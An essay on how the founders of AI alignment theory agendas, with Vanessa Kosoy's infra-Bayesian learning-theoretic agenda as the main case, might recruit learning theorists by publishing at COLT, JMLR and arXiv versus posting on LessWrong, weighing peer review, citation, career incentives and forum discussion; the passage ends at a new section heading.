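# Academic publication as a way to recruit learning theorists into AI alignment

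## Learning theory, alignment agendas and the places they publish

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group works with definitions and proofs, and several of its research programmes, or agendas, began as long series of posts by one or two people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites. Such an agenda has its own definitions and open problems, and its founder's view of which problems to attack first, but it tends to lack people to work on them. The natural place to look for these people is learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from data or interaction, how fast, and with how much computation.

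The founder of an alignment agenda can try to reach learning theorists through the conferences and journals they already follow, or keep posting to forums whose readers already care about alignment. The fullest test case is the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who trained in mathematics and spent years as a software engineer. Its results appeared on LessWrong from 2020, and at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and in the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) in 2025.

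### Regret and realizability

The standard first example in the theory is a slot machine with two levers, called a two-armed bandit. Suppose the left arm pays a dollar on 60% of pulls and the right arm on 50%, but the player knows neither figure. Someone who knew both would pull the left arm a thousand times and collect $600 on average. The player has to try both arms to learn which is better. If 200 of the thousand pulls go to the right arm, the player collects $580 on average. The $20 difference is the player's regret, which is the gap between what a learner collects and what a stated benchmark policy would have collected.

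Theorists try to prove an upper limit on regret that holds whatever the odds turn out to be. On this machine, pulling at random costs $50 per thousand pulls, however long play continues. With a good algorithm, regret grows far more slowly than the number of pulls, so the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero. Theorists then say the algorithm has learned. Regret depends heavily on the benchmark, and the same player can look excellent compared with the best single arm but hopeless compared with the best arm at every moment.

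Any such proof needs an assumption about the machine. In the easy version the odds never change, so the player's hypotheses are all possible pairs of odds, and the real machine is one of those pairs. Theorists call this assumption realizability. If the casino's owner watches the game and lowers the odds on whichever arm the player has come to favour, no fixed pair of odds describes the machine. The player can keep estimating, but the proof no longer applies.

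Learning theorists have known this for a long time and have partial remedies. In the adversarial bandit problem, rewards can follow any pattern, and the player still has a guarantee on performance relative to the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy (2025) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that this guarantee requires either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary with the arm in some regular way. Reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions change the situation it faces next, is the part of the theory closest to an agent acting in the world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her programme, Kosoy notes that theorists have a rich account of prediction without realizability but only scattered results for reinforcement learning.

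### What Kosoy wants from the theory

She aims for a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. She argues in the overview that with such a theory, researchers could set up a model and prove inside it that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state conjectures as well supported as the ones cryptographers rely on. The remaining doubt would then be about the model's assumptions, which people can inspect. She also thinks that experiments without theory are a poor guide to systems nobody has built yet. She told Will Petillo in an interview that a trend in today's models may break in tomorrow's, and that people who only extrapolate the trend will not predict this. Regret bounds are relevant because they quantify how fast a system learns. If an AI system has to learn human values, its designers need to know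 whether it can do so from a practical amount of data.

Kosoy rejects realizability, the assumption that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses. A real agent can only use hypotheses it has the computing power to work with, and the world contains things more complicated than that, such as other agents. It also contains the agent itself, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Two agents that try to simulate each other also get into an infinite loop. Realizability is a harmless simplification when the environment is a slot machine, but it is false for an AI system among people and other AI systems. The usual Bayesian theorem, that predictions converge on the truth if realizability holds, then no longer applies.

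In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an endless string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no opinion about the odd-numbered ones, which may follow a pattern that no computer could produce. An ordinary Bayesian has to predict the odd bits too, and may do it badly. An infra-Bayesian agent starts with some confidence in each of many partial hypotheses, and if the world fits one of them, the agent can learn that and exploit it.

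Where a hypothesis leaves something open, the agent plans for the worst case. If the agent in the casino with the meddling owner has learned that the left arm pays at least 45% of the time whatever the owner does, while the right arm could pay anything between 30% and 80%, it pulls the left arm. Its regret is measured against the best result that a fully informed player could *guarantee*, which here is $450 per thousand pulls. This is a weaker guarantee than the classical one, as Kosoy acknowledges in the JMLR paper, and if the owner happens to let the right arm pay well, the agent earns less than it could have. Her example there is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The algorithm can't model the concerts, weather and drivers' reactions to previous settings that affect traffic, but a setting that does well under the worst plausible traffic may be all the city needs.

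The idea of using sets of probabilities is older than the agenda. The general approach is called imprecise probability, and economists and decision theorists already use it. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty was the connection to reinforcement learning. Since academics already work on related ideas, ordinary publication is at least a realistic option for the agenda.

### Where the work can appear

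In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. Experts review full papers, and the accepted ones go into permanent proceedings. COLT is the specialist conference for learning theory, and its readers are the most important audience for an agenda like Kosoy's. PMLR's proceedings volume, *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026), contains about 190 papers. The 23 topics in COLT's *Call for Papers* for that year include reinforcement learning, online decision-making and game theory, and a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian agent could go under any of the three. Alignment is not listed. The organisers also encourage authors who are new to the conference. Appel and Kosoy had a paper there in 2025, on regret bounds for set-valued hypotheses, and Kosoy had another, "Ambiguous Online Learning", in 2026.

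COLT's program chairs select papers with the help of area chairs and reviewers. Reviewers do not see the authors' names, but a paper's area chair does and may disclose them to a reviewer who asks during the rebuttal period. A submission must include all proofs, but reviewers judge its merit mainly on the first 12 pages. For 2026, COLT took submissions until 4 February, released reviews on 3 April, gave authors a week to respond and announced decisions by 4 May. The conference began on 29 June, nearly five months after the deadline, which is fast by academic standards. But there is only one deadline a year, and COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lists the next one as 29 January.

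COLT also has a session for open problems, which suits an author who wants help more than credit. Its *Call for Open Problems* warned that the 2026 session would have fewer places for open submissions than usual, because the organisers had set some aside for invited contributors. One of the session's two chairs was Shay Moran of the Technion in Haifa, and Kosoy is a doctoral student in his group.

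NeurIPS, the general conference on machine learning, is more than 25 times larger. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, just under a quarter. The review involved 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Theory is one of about twenty topics in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, and a theorist there competes for attention with work on robotics and computer vision. The main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of main text and lets authors mark a paper as a theory contribution so that reviewers assess it as one. For the 2026 conference, authors submitted papers by 6 May, received decisions on 24 September and present in December.

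JMLR takes submissions all year, and machine-learning researchers who like long, complete papers read it. An editor-in-chief screens each manuscript and passes it to an action editor, who picks three reviewers and makes the decision. JMLR gives the average time to a decision as around three months. Kosoy's bandit paper took eight months from submission to publication, including a revision. It is 75 pages long, which no conference would print as a main text, though JMLR asks authors to justify anything above 50. JMLR's instructions also say that anyone who introduces new terminology should explain why the existing terms are insufficient, which bears directly on homemade agendas. A journal paper can also reach a conference audience later, as NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter that 16 JMLR papers would have a place at that year's meeting.

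Mathematics journals work more slowly. An editor, normally a working mathematician, sends the paper to one or two referees who are supposed to check the proofs, and a year's wait is normal. Readers are specialists in the subfield. These journals suit the parts of alignment theory that rely on logic better than they suit regret bounds. The logic-based work could go to a venue such as the Journal of Symbolic Logic.

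arXiv, the free repository where most theorists put their papers before or during review, is the quickest of the academic outlets. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, without refereeing it, and it usually goes online within days. Theorists follow the daily listings in their own categories, so a paper there reaches them without any conference's approval, provided that the title and abstract mean something to them.

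A post can go up on LessWrong the day its author finishes it. Anyone can open an account. Moderators review newcomers' first contributions, and after that readers' votes determine how prominent a post becomes. Only approved members post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's readers are mostly people who work on alignment or would like to, while LessWrong's readership is much broader. Kosoy's list of posts shows 40 points and 5 comments for her May 2024 announcement of the bandit result, and 120 points and 48 comments for a question about skincare products she had posted eight days earlier. Points reflect how many readers thought a post worth voting for, but a founder looking for theorists may need only three of the right readers. LessWrong also carries things no journal would print, and Kosoy's list includes a vacancy for a mathematician,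 a prize and a call for people who want a mentor.

One result can appear in several of these outlets. Kosoy put *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) on arXiv on 9 May and linked to it from LessWrong the next day. The JMLR version came out fourteen months later, in July 2025. A forum post therefore doesn't rule out a refereed paper, and the two compete mainly for the author's time.

### From noticing a result to changing jobs

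"Recruitment" can mean anything from a glance at an abstract to a new career. Six stages cover the range.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing a result | Kosoy comes across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general AI, by chance |
| Reading it | She studies this work and goes on to posts about AI on LessWrong |
| Citing it | In her JMLR paper she cites Tian and colleagues on learning to play zero-sum games |
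| Working on one of its problems | A bandit specialist looks for a computationally efficient algorithm for infra-Bayesian bandits |
| Adopting the agenda | Appel writes the infra-Bayesianism posts with Kosoy and, years later, the COLT 2025 paper |
| Changing jobs for it | Kosoy moves from software to alignment research, first with money from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then full time with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund |

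The hypothetical bandit specialist would be working on a real open problem. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, her forum post on the result, Kosoy guesses that there is no efficient algorithm yet because nobody has got around to finding one. Somebody could find one simply because they enjoy the problem, and never think about alignment again. The agenda would still gain a theorem and perhaps a contact.

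A citation is weaker evidence that a theorist has been recruited. Kosoy cites Tian and colleagues to explain that their bounds and hers are not comparable, since their setting is more general in one respect and hers in another, but that doesn't mean they recruited her. Authors cite similar work to show how their own relates to it, and JMLR requires them to do so. A citation does show that a theorist knew of a result and thought it close enough to mention. That is some evidence that the first two stages have happened, but little evidence of the last three, which are the ones Kosoy needs. She told Petillo that the bottleneck was "just in having more people working on this theory".

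Three rows of the table cover Kosoy's own history, which led her into alignment in general; she founded the agenda she works on. Recruiting someone to a particular person's programme is harder than recruiting them to alignment as a field. The UK's AI Security Institute recruits for the field. *Learning Theory*, a page in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, presents learning theory as a way to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. A theorist who already studies generalisation in neural networks can begin there with familiar definitions and a problem of their own choosing.

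A newcomer to Kosoy's programme has more to learn. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes ordinary papers on reinforcement learning theory, which a COLT author may already know, but also "Functional Decision Theory", a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI about how to act when others can predict your choices. The 2023 overview adds terms that few people outside the forums use, such as infradistributions, Cartesian privilege (an agent's unwarranted assumption that it occupies a special place in the universe) and Physicalist Superimitation. Soares has argued that adding researchers to someone else's alignment programme does not help much. Kosoy disagrees about her own, which she says has plenty of problems that people could work on in parallel.

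The problems would still be the ones Kosoy chose, in her order of priority. In the overview, she gives the theory of deep learning a low priority, partly because academics already pay it a lot of attention and partly because breakthroughs there might make AI systems more capable before anyone can align them. The Alignment Project succeeds when a deep-learning theorist takes up the Institute's questions, whereas Kosoy would have to persuade the same person to work on something else.

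## The case for publishing in academic venues

The argument for publishing is older than infra-Bayesianism. In early 2011 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was about ten years old and had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director later that year, wanted it to start. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser (2011) wrote that academics who studied machine ethics lagged behind the Institute's thinking because nobody had presented it to them "in their language, in their journals".

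In June 2012 Alyssa Vance posted on LessWrong a list of objections to academic papers, and Muehlhauser answered them one by one. His comment, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser, 2012), is titled after the claim he was disputing. ("Friendly AI" was an early name for aligned AI.) He conceded that almost all the thinking happened in conversation and on mailing lists, and that the day before he had covered more ground in three hours with three colleagues than a 20-page paper could hold.

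In a second comment, *what do you view as the purpose of SIAI's publishing papers?*, Muehlhauser (2012) listed what the papers were for: to interest people whom cheaper methods miss, save time on explanations, gain credibility, show that the Institute could do serious research, and make its staff write more carefully. He later noticed that he had not thought to include producing original research. His case is therefore mostly about readers, and how the ones the Institute wanted to reach decide what to read.

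### Peer review as a filter

Muehlhauser wrote that many able people are very busy and choose their reading by asking "Did they bother to pass peer review?" His example was a famous scientist who receives several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month. The scientist can't read them all and needs a quick way to judge which are worth reading. A learning theorist who hears of a new theory of agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kosoy's long bandit paper appeared in JMLR, so a theorist at least knows that reviewers have already been through it.

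Peer review matters less to specialists because, as a commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011) pointed out, they can judge a paper in their area unaided. Readers from neighbouring areas rely on referees to stop an author from overclaiming or describing earlier work selectively. A learning theorist reading a paper on infra-Bayesianism is somewhere in between, able to check a regret bound but less able to tell whether the framework around it is sound.

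A mathematician in the same thread said that colleagues are more likely to look at a preprint once a major journal has accepted it, and called the effect weak but definitely present. This is one person's impression, but mathematics is much closer to learning theory than the philosophy Muehlhauser mostly had in mind.

Muehlhauser cited Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, and Jason Matheny, who later became head of the RAND Corporation, as evidence that papers bring people in. Both had come to work on existential risk through "Astronomical Waste", a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how much humanity stands to lose if it never reaches its potential. He said he was still gathering data on others and did not yet have permission to share it. Beckstead and Matheny are good recruits, but "Astronomical Waste" makes a moral argument that takes no special training to follow, and it persuaded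 them to join a cause, not to learn someone else's mathematics.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to peer review. Muehlhauser said that far more people read the Institute's papers, and those of Bostrom's group at Oxford, on the organisations' own websites than in the journals. Bostrom's papers had made another commenter in the thread much more interested in the field. The commenter credited this partly to the prestige of peer review, but more to the papers being clear, rigorous and self-contained, which an author can achieve without a referee.

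Peer review may help more with readers who distrust the source. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A theorist who feels this way may close a LessWrong page on sight, and publishing the same work in COLT's proceedings avoids that association. But Saphra also says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so this reassurance probably matters less than it did in 2012.

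Muehlhauser's filter has another problem today, because the word "bother" implies that a paper is a sign of effort. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, reports that a coding agent can turn a few seed papers and a generic outline of the research process into a plausible workshop submission within hours. Since a neat PDF no longer shows that anyone worked hard on it, readers now have more reason to wait for a referee's opinion, provided that referees can keep up with submissions.

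### Being found and cited

Academics search for earlier work in Google Scholar and similar indexes, where an arXiv paper shows up much more reliably than a forum post. For example, a theorist writing a paper on bandits might search for work that combines them with imprecise probability, find Kosoy's paper and cite it. Each citation makes the next a little more likely, because other researchers can find the paper in reference lists and may be more willing to open one that has already been cited. Even a good forum post may get none of these citations. People who compile evidence reviews for governments and companies also often leave out anything that the indexes don't cover.

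Commenters in the 2012 thread noted that academics writing for journals would rather cite a journal article than a website. They also noted that an idea has to enter the academic literature only once, after which academics can pass it among themselves.

This is a recruitment argument, but it covers only the early stages of noticing, reading and citing. It also depends on somebody providing the first citation, and many papers never get one. A journal isn't strictly necessary, either. One commenter in the 2011 thread had just read a Rutgers philosophy dissertation whose introduction named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and "Creating Friendly AI", a 2001 document by Eliezer Yudkowsky that had never been in a journal. The dissertation discussed "Creating Friendly AI" at greater length than either of the others.

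A preprint provides nearly all of these benefits, since Google Scholar indexes arXiv and other papers can cite preprints. It also gives a result a public date in a form that academics recognise. If a result exists only as a forum post, someone could extend it slightly, publish the extension and receive academic credit for the whole. Preventing this does more to protect the author than to recruit anyone, but it would matter to a student deciding whether to work in the area.

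### What writing for outsiders exposes

Alignment researchers divide their time between doing research, explaining the results to people who already worry about AI risk, and explaining them to academics who don't. Advocates of publication think researchers spend too little time explaining their work to academics. They also think researchers explain it badly to one another, and argue that if forum posts were clear enough for their own readers, turning the best of them into papers would take much less extra work.

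The same advocates accept that academics produce too many visible signs of progress, for instance by splitting one result across several papers. But they also worry that a researcher who never faces outside readers can easily mistake a piece of work for real progress when a referee would quickly have found an older version of it or a hole in the reasoning. People disagree about whether this check is worth the time it takes from research, and the case for forums depends heavily on the objection that it isn't.

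Muehlhauser's example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), in which Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". To explain "volition", Yudkowsky described someone who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A, when it is actually in box B. He says the person decides to take box A, but their volition is for box B. Muehlhauser replied that philosophers already have words for this, since they would say the person wants the diamond as an end and box A as a means, and that there is a large literature on what people would want if they were fully informed.

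Yudkowsky also confused two operations under the unfamiliar word "extrapolation": correcting a mistake about the boxes, and working out what people would want if they had grown up differently. Better information leads the person to choose box B, but a different upbringing might leave them with no interest in diamonds. The second operation changes what the person ultimately wants, and an AI designer needs a separate argument for allowing it. Muehlhauser thought mainstream journals would reject the paper for combining the two without justification, and he said it contained no citations. Yudkowsky hadn't written it for a journal, so nobody had made him separate the two operations.

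Reviewers of two of his book chapters sent him a mix of useful and useless comments. He acted on the useful ones, ignored the rest, and published chapters he considered significantly better.

Peer review can help recruitment indirectly by improving the quality of papers. A theorist who recognises an old idea presented under a new name without credit has a good reason to stop reading. A referee who knows the literature can get the author to fix this before the wider field sees the paper.

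### Publications that count

The career argument concerns people who are already interested. A doctoral student in learning theory has a few years to build a record, and hiring committees look at refereed papers. If the student spends one of those years solving an open problem in infra-Bayesianism and can only post the solution on LessWrong, rather than publish it at COLT, they have a gap to explain, while a competitor who spent the year on ordinary bandits has a paper. Such a gap matters less for tenured professors, but students and postdocs often have more time to learn a new framework.

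The founders of a new refereed journal for alignment are counting on academic career incentives. In *An Alignment Journal*, its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026), promise that taking part should be "a justifiable use of time toward your career goals". In a later post on its policies, Alignment Journal complains that workshops don't give authors formal publications for career progression, and that universities generally don't reward experts for reviewing work on forums. So it plans to provide the formalities that universities expect, such as permanent identifiers for articles and researchers.

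It also intends to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 a paper, and to look for many of them in neighbouring disciplines. This could recruit people in a way the usual arguments overlook, because a learning theorist who agrees to referee an infra-Bayesian paper has to read it closely, which nobody on a forum is obliged to do. It would reach only two or three people per paper, but an agenda's founder might welcome even that many.

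Of the arguments for publishing, this one is the most relevant to the later stages of recruitment, because working on an agenda's problems takes months or years that a young theorist has to account for. Publication removes that obstacle, but a student who finds infra-Bayesianism dull will not take it up just because COLT accepts papers on it. A new journal will also mean little to most hiring committees for some years, while COLT already carries some weight.

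Kosoy does not seem to have explained publicly why she submits to COLT and JMLR. Her LessWrong profile comes closest, describing her doctoral research and her work for two alignment organisations, CORAL and ALTER, as "one and the same". Refereed papers are a normal part of a doctorate, so she would have reason to publish them even if she expected no recruits from it. In February 2025, she used LessWrong to look for people for a mentorship programme. She does apparently think refereeing is worth some of her time, since Alignment Journal lists her on its senior editorial board, alongside established theorists such as Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, who works on reinforcement learning.

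### From post to preprint to refereed paper

Advocates of academic publication propose that authors post a result on a forum first, then develop it into a paper for an academic venue if that seems worth the work. Few want authors to stop posting on forums.

| Step | What advocates say it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Quick reactions from people who know the agenda | Many academics never see it, or don't take it seriously |
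| arXiv preprint | A place in academic search results, citations and a dated claim to the result | Moderators may refuse it, and no expert has to comment |
| Refereed paper | Expert criticism, a sign that busy readers trust and a publication that counts for jobs | Months of delay and considerably more work |

Posting to arXiv, the middle step, seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, but acceptance isn't guaranteed. First-time authors may need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there. Moderators rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of how a small neural network learns to generalise, first as a "blog post" and then without explanation after Nanda had typeset it properly. Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, became an arXiv paper after he, David Manheim and others had spent roughly another hundred hours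 on it.

An author with a preprint can also submit it to a journal to get reviews, then decide whether the revisions are worth making. Muehlhauser took this attitude in 2012, saying that the Institute would not spend 30 hours on changes that it thought didn't improve a paper. He could refuse such changes because his researchers' careers didn't depend on a particular journal, but a doctoral student would usually have to make them.

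Alignment Journal makes part of the sequence compulsory by requiring authors to post a preprint under their own names before review, except for types of paper that the repositories don't take. It lists learning theory among the topics it welcomes. It began inviting selected submissions in 2026 and plans to open to everyone in October. But a paper published there can't also appear at COLT, and the journal judges a paper's value by whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some *alignment researchers* to read now. It will consider an expanded version of a conference paper if the author adds something substantial, such as new theorems, but restoring proofs omitted from the conference version is not enough. An author who wants to reach learning theorists should therefore send the result to COLT first and keep the expanded version for the journal.

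## The case for publishing on forums first

Alyssa Vance listed eleven objections to academic papers on LessWrong, which Muehlhauser answered in 2012. Vance complained that papers take months or years to come out, that hardly anyone reads them, and that most people outside universities can't access them. Vance also argued that academia selects for conformity and that the ideas the Singularity Institute worked on had not come from academia. Vance shared a version of the list on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum* (apsec112, 2012).

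Many commenters there replied that nobody uses papers for discussion. They said academics talk in labs, at conferences and by email, and write papers to preserve the results for people who need them later. One commenter had needed to solve a particular kind of matrix equation on a distributed computer and found papers that explained how. Vance answered that the list mainly targeted philosophy papers. The list included the complaint that authors settle on a conclusion first and then build an argument for it, and Vance agreed that this is less of a concern in mathematics.

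The complaint that papers are hard to access has also weakened, at least in learning theory, since anyone can read COLT's proceedings and JMLR online for free. But academic publication is still slow, and few people read the papers. Two other arguments for forums are more directly about recruitment. A post can explain why a theorem matters for alignment, and academic venues may attract people who then drift towards whatever is publishable.

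### Time and readers

Alignment researchers disagree widely about how much refereed publication slows research. One who favours publishing estimates that turning a rough preprint that close collaborators can follow into a published paper takes 10–20% of a project's time. Another thinks publishing would cut some people's research by half or more, because the need to publish can change what they choose to work on. If an agenda has two full-time researchers and publishing takes 20% of their time, it loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time researcher, and recruiting one half-time theorist through the papers would make up for the loss. If publishing takes 50%, the papers have to bring in a full-time theorist just to break even, not counting the hours the founders spend teaching the newcomer.

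People who prefer forums doubt that papers attract many readers. One alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience sometimes reads a journal paper closely, contacts the author, and hears that probably nobody else has read it that closely except collaborators and referees. This researcher writes some posts for neuroscientists, without alignment jargon, and emails scientists whose work comes up in them. After two years of full-time work, the researcher was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same hours had gone into journal papers.

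This is one person's estimate, and the emails may have helped as much as the posts. An author can email a preprint to a theorist just as easily. A colleague pointed out that the neuroscience writer was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that academics are slow to take early-career people seriously without a more visible record.

Informal drafts have long circulated faster than journal papers. One Hacker News commenter quoted an old guide for students at MIT's AI lab, in which an imaginary researcher sends a draft to ten friends, who copy it for their own friends. A five-page conference version comes out within about a year. The journal version appears about three years after the original idea, when insiders have known about it for almost as long. A forum works like this network with open membership, which helps students far from any research centre. But learning theorists get their drafts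 from one another, and a post on the Alignment Forum mostly reaches its existing readers.

A preprint avoids most of the delay. Kosoy's bandit paper was on arXiv before she linked to it from LessWrong, so the forum did not make it public any sooner. Even the neuroscience writer thinks a preprint is sometimes a great choice. But the author still has to write the paper, which is probably most of the work when the manuscript is as long as Kosoy's. A founder who posts only a short summary and a proof sketch saves much more time, but gives theorists less to check.

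Advocates of publication also think researchers undervalue it because they weigh their own effort against their own benefit, when most of the benefit goes to other people in the field. Some suspect, more cynically, that leaving work unpublished protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to join has to ask them. Defenders of forums reply that anyone can read the posts for free and that writing papers is tedious. The tedium seems enough to explain why researchers don't write them.

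### Criticism in the open

On a forum, someone can object to a post and get an answer from the author the same day, and everyone else can read the exchange. Referees' reports usually go only to the author and the editors, often months after submission. A good comment thread also helps newcomers learn, because it shows which assumptions other people found hard to accept and how the author defended them, most of which published papers leave out.

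In *Waste papers*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson hoped that permanently archived discussions would eventually replace papers altogether in his field. They would look like the emails that co-authors exchange before writing anything up, in which one person proposes a proof, another asks about an awkward case, and the first suggests a fix. Aaronson thinks the result would be as reliable as a paper. He points out that Alan Turing published corrections to his 1936 paper on computability, and that hardly anyone knows or cares. But he assumes that the people in the discussion are serious researchers, and someone posting on a forum can't ensure that.

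Conference reviewers often fail to do what referees are supposed to do. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel (2026) calls most of the comments in one batch of rejections "cursory and incorrect". In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, he writes that reviewers of machine-learning papers very rarely have time to go through the proofs, reproduce the experiments or search for missing related work. He is describing machine learning as a whole, and COLT's reviewers may well be more careful with proofs.

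Forums only do better if the right critics take part. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one commenter was unenthusiastic about leaving reviews to forum users. The commenter expected these reviews to be weak on detail, because comments on existing posts seldom engage with the details and typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Kosoy's announcement of her bandit result drew only a handful of comments. A sweeping claim about AI can attract dozens of objections in a day, but a specialist may need several days to check a long proof, and few specialists use the forums.

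The habits that make forums useful for early work may also make them worse at testing finished work. Regular users defend tolerating half-formed ideas, because people can't work towards the right concepts if readers attack every gap. But someone who has finished a theorem wants readers to look for gaps. The outsiders best equipped to find them may not try. Someone who showed LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning found that some couldn't connect the argument to enough mathematics or code even to call it wrong.

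Slower feedback can also be better. Yoshua Bengio argues in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* that repeated exchanges between authors and referees at a journal should lead to better work. Forums may also lose their speed advantage soon. Raffel suggests a venue, perhaps for AI-generated papers, where an AI reviewer would accept or reject each submission within minutes, although he thinks acceptance would only indicate that a paper met the basic requirements.

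### Explaining why a theorem matters

The JMLR paper illustrates its theory with a city's traffic lights. In a forum post about the same theorem, Kosoy can explain why realizability fails for AI systems, how the theorem helps, and which problem she would like someone to solve next. A theorist who responds to that post has probably accepted the problem as well as the mathematics. A theorist who reads only the paper might improve its regret bound without learning which improvements would help alignment.

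Academic reviewing gives authors little reason to discuss the wider motive for their work. The commenter who doubted forum reviews also thought that referees put little effort into judging whether a paper's problem matters, and usually just check that academia already recognises it. Someone submitting an infra-Bayesian result to COLT is therefore better off presenting it as a result about bandits, which reviewers know, and keeping the part about AI short.

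Part of MIRI's purpose was to attract people who shared its concern. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed, without much enthusiasm, that the institute was trying both to do useful work and to attract the right community of people. He had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AI project on the verge of destroying the world and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project's members would need to have worked with a high level of concern from the start. If Yudkowsky is right, a theorist who proves an infra-Bayesian theorem without ever thinking about AI has still contributed something, but only people who share the concern can use it.

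A paper can link, in one sentence, to a forum post that explains the motivation for the work. COLT reviews papers anonymously, so a link to the author's own post probably has to wait until after acceptance, but it can go in the preprint immediately. Many readers won't follow the link, but those who do will often be the people a research agenda most needs, because they can already understand the mathematics and want to know what it is for.

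Agreement from Alignment Forum readers is also poor evidence that a post would persuade a theorist who wasn't already interested in alignment, because most of those readers were. Supporters of forums expect good ideas to reach academia anyway, through researchers who belong to both communities and curious outsiders who gradually learn the jargon. Kosoy, who belongs to both communities, still submits to COLT.

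### What a neat problem attracts

Academic careers depend on publishable results, and tractable problems produce them most reliably. A theorist who joins an agenda because one problem is neat may leave for the next neat problem. Suppose a bandit specialist finds an efficient algorithm for infra-Bayesian bandits. Kosoy might then want help working out how an agent could learn human values, but a paper slightly improving the regret bound for the same bandits would be a safer next step. After a few such papers, the specialist is doing good mathematics that has little to do with alignment.

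The same pressure exists elsewhere in academia. One former physics student did a side project that probably helped solar-cell research more than any of their official projects, but left it out of the dissertation because it wasn't the kind of novel physics that advances a career.

Alignment theory may be especially prone to drift because many of its central problems have no precise form yet. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a July 2026 LessWrong post by a mathematician, compared the field with computability theory, where most problems are intractable and researchers make progress by working where there is enough structure. The commenter's example from alignment was counterlogicals, claims about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. No such situation can exist, so someone has to do the philosophical work of listing the properties a good theory of counterlogicals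 should have before a mathematician can start. The problem may lose its relevance to AI as it is made precise. A working mathematician in the thread had the same impression.

TsviBT, another commenter in the thread, was more pessimistic. Someone had recalled that MIRI told people around 2012 to 2014 that alignment looks like a programming problem but is more of a mathematics problem. TsviBT added that it looks like a mathematics problem but is more of a philosophical and conceptual one, and that pointing people at the parts that matter doesn't seem to work. TsviBT thought people were not inclined to live with an unanswered question for years, or to keep a whole large problem in mind while making progress on pieces of it. TsviBT didn't claim to know why, but suggested explanations including overconfidence, a lack of ability, and the possibility that TsviBT was deluded.

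Another commenter asked about MIRI's attempt to "nerd-snipe" mathematicians, which meant giving them alignment problems so attractive that they couldn't leave them alone. Had it won over anyone who would otherwise have dismissed the general arguments, or produced obviously useful work? Nobody in the thread offered an example. This is weak evidence, but someone drawn into alignment by a puzzle could easily have been reading LessWrong that day. One mathematician in the thread was trying something similar again, and had that same day put online a collection of more than 100 pages of open problems that AI models had generated under eight research agendas.

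These comments are better evidence against relying on neat problems than for publishing on forums. TsviBT's complaint applies to people in general, including longtime readers of alignment posts. If they won't stay with the important questions either, publishing a theorem on LessWrong instead of at COLT doesn't help. Forum readers also get distracted, as the votes for Kosoy's skincare question showed.

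How much drift matters also depends on the agenda. Kosoy's has room for several people at once, and its missing bandit algorithm is both neat and useful. A theorist who solves two such problems and then loses interest has still helped Kosoy. If TsviBT is right that the hard part is conceptual, those two solutions are worth much less.

AI may strengthen the selection argument. The mathematician who wrote the July post reported that amateurs were asking GPT for career-defining theorems and getting them. The precisely stated problems that appeal to theorists are also the easiest to hand to an AI system. An agenda's founder may soon need fewer people who can solve such problems and more who understand the aim well enough to decide which problems to state.

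## What it costs to put an agenda's results into standard terms

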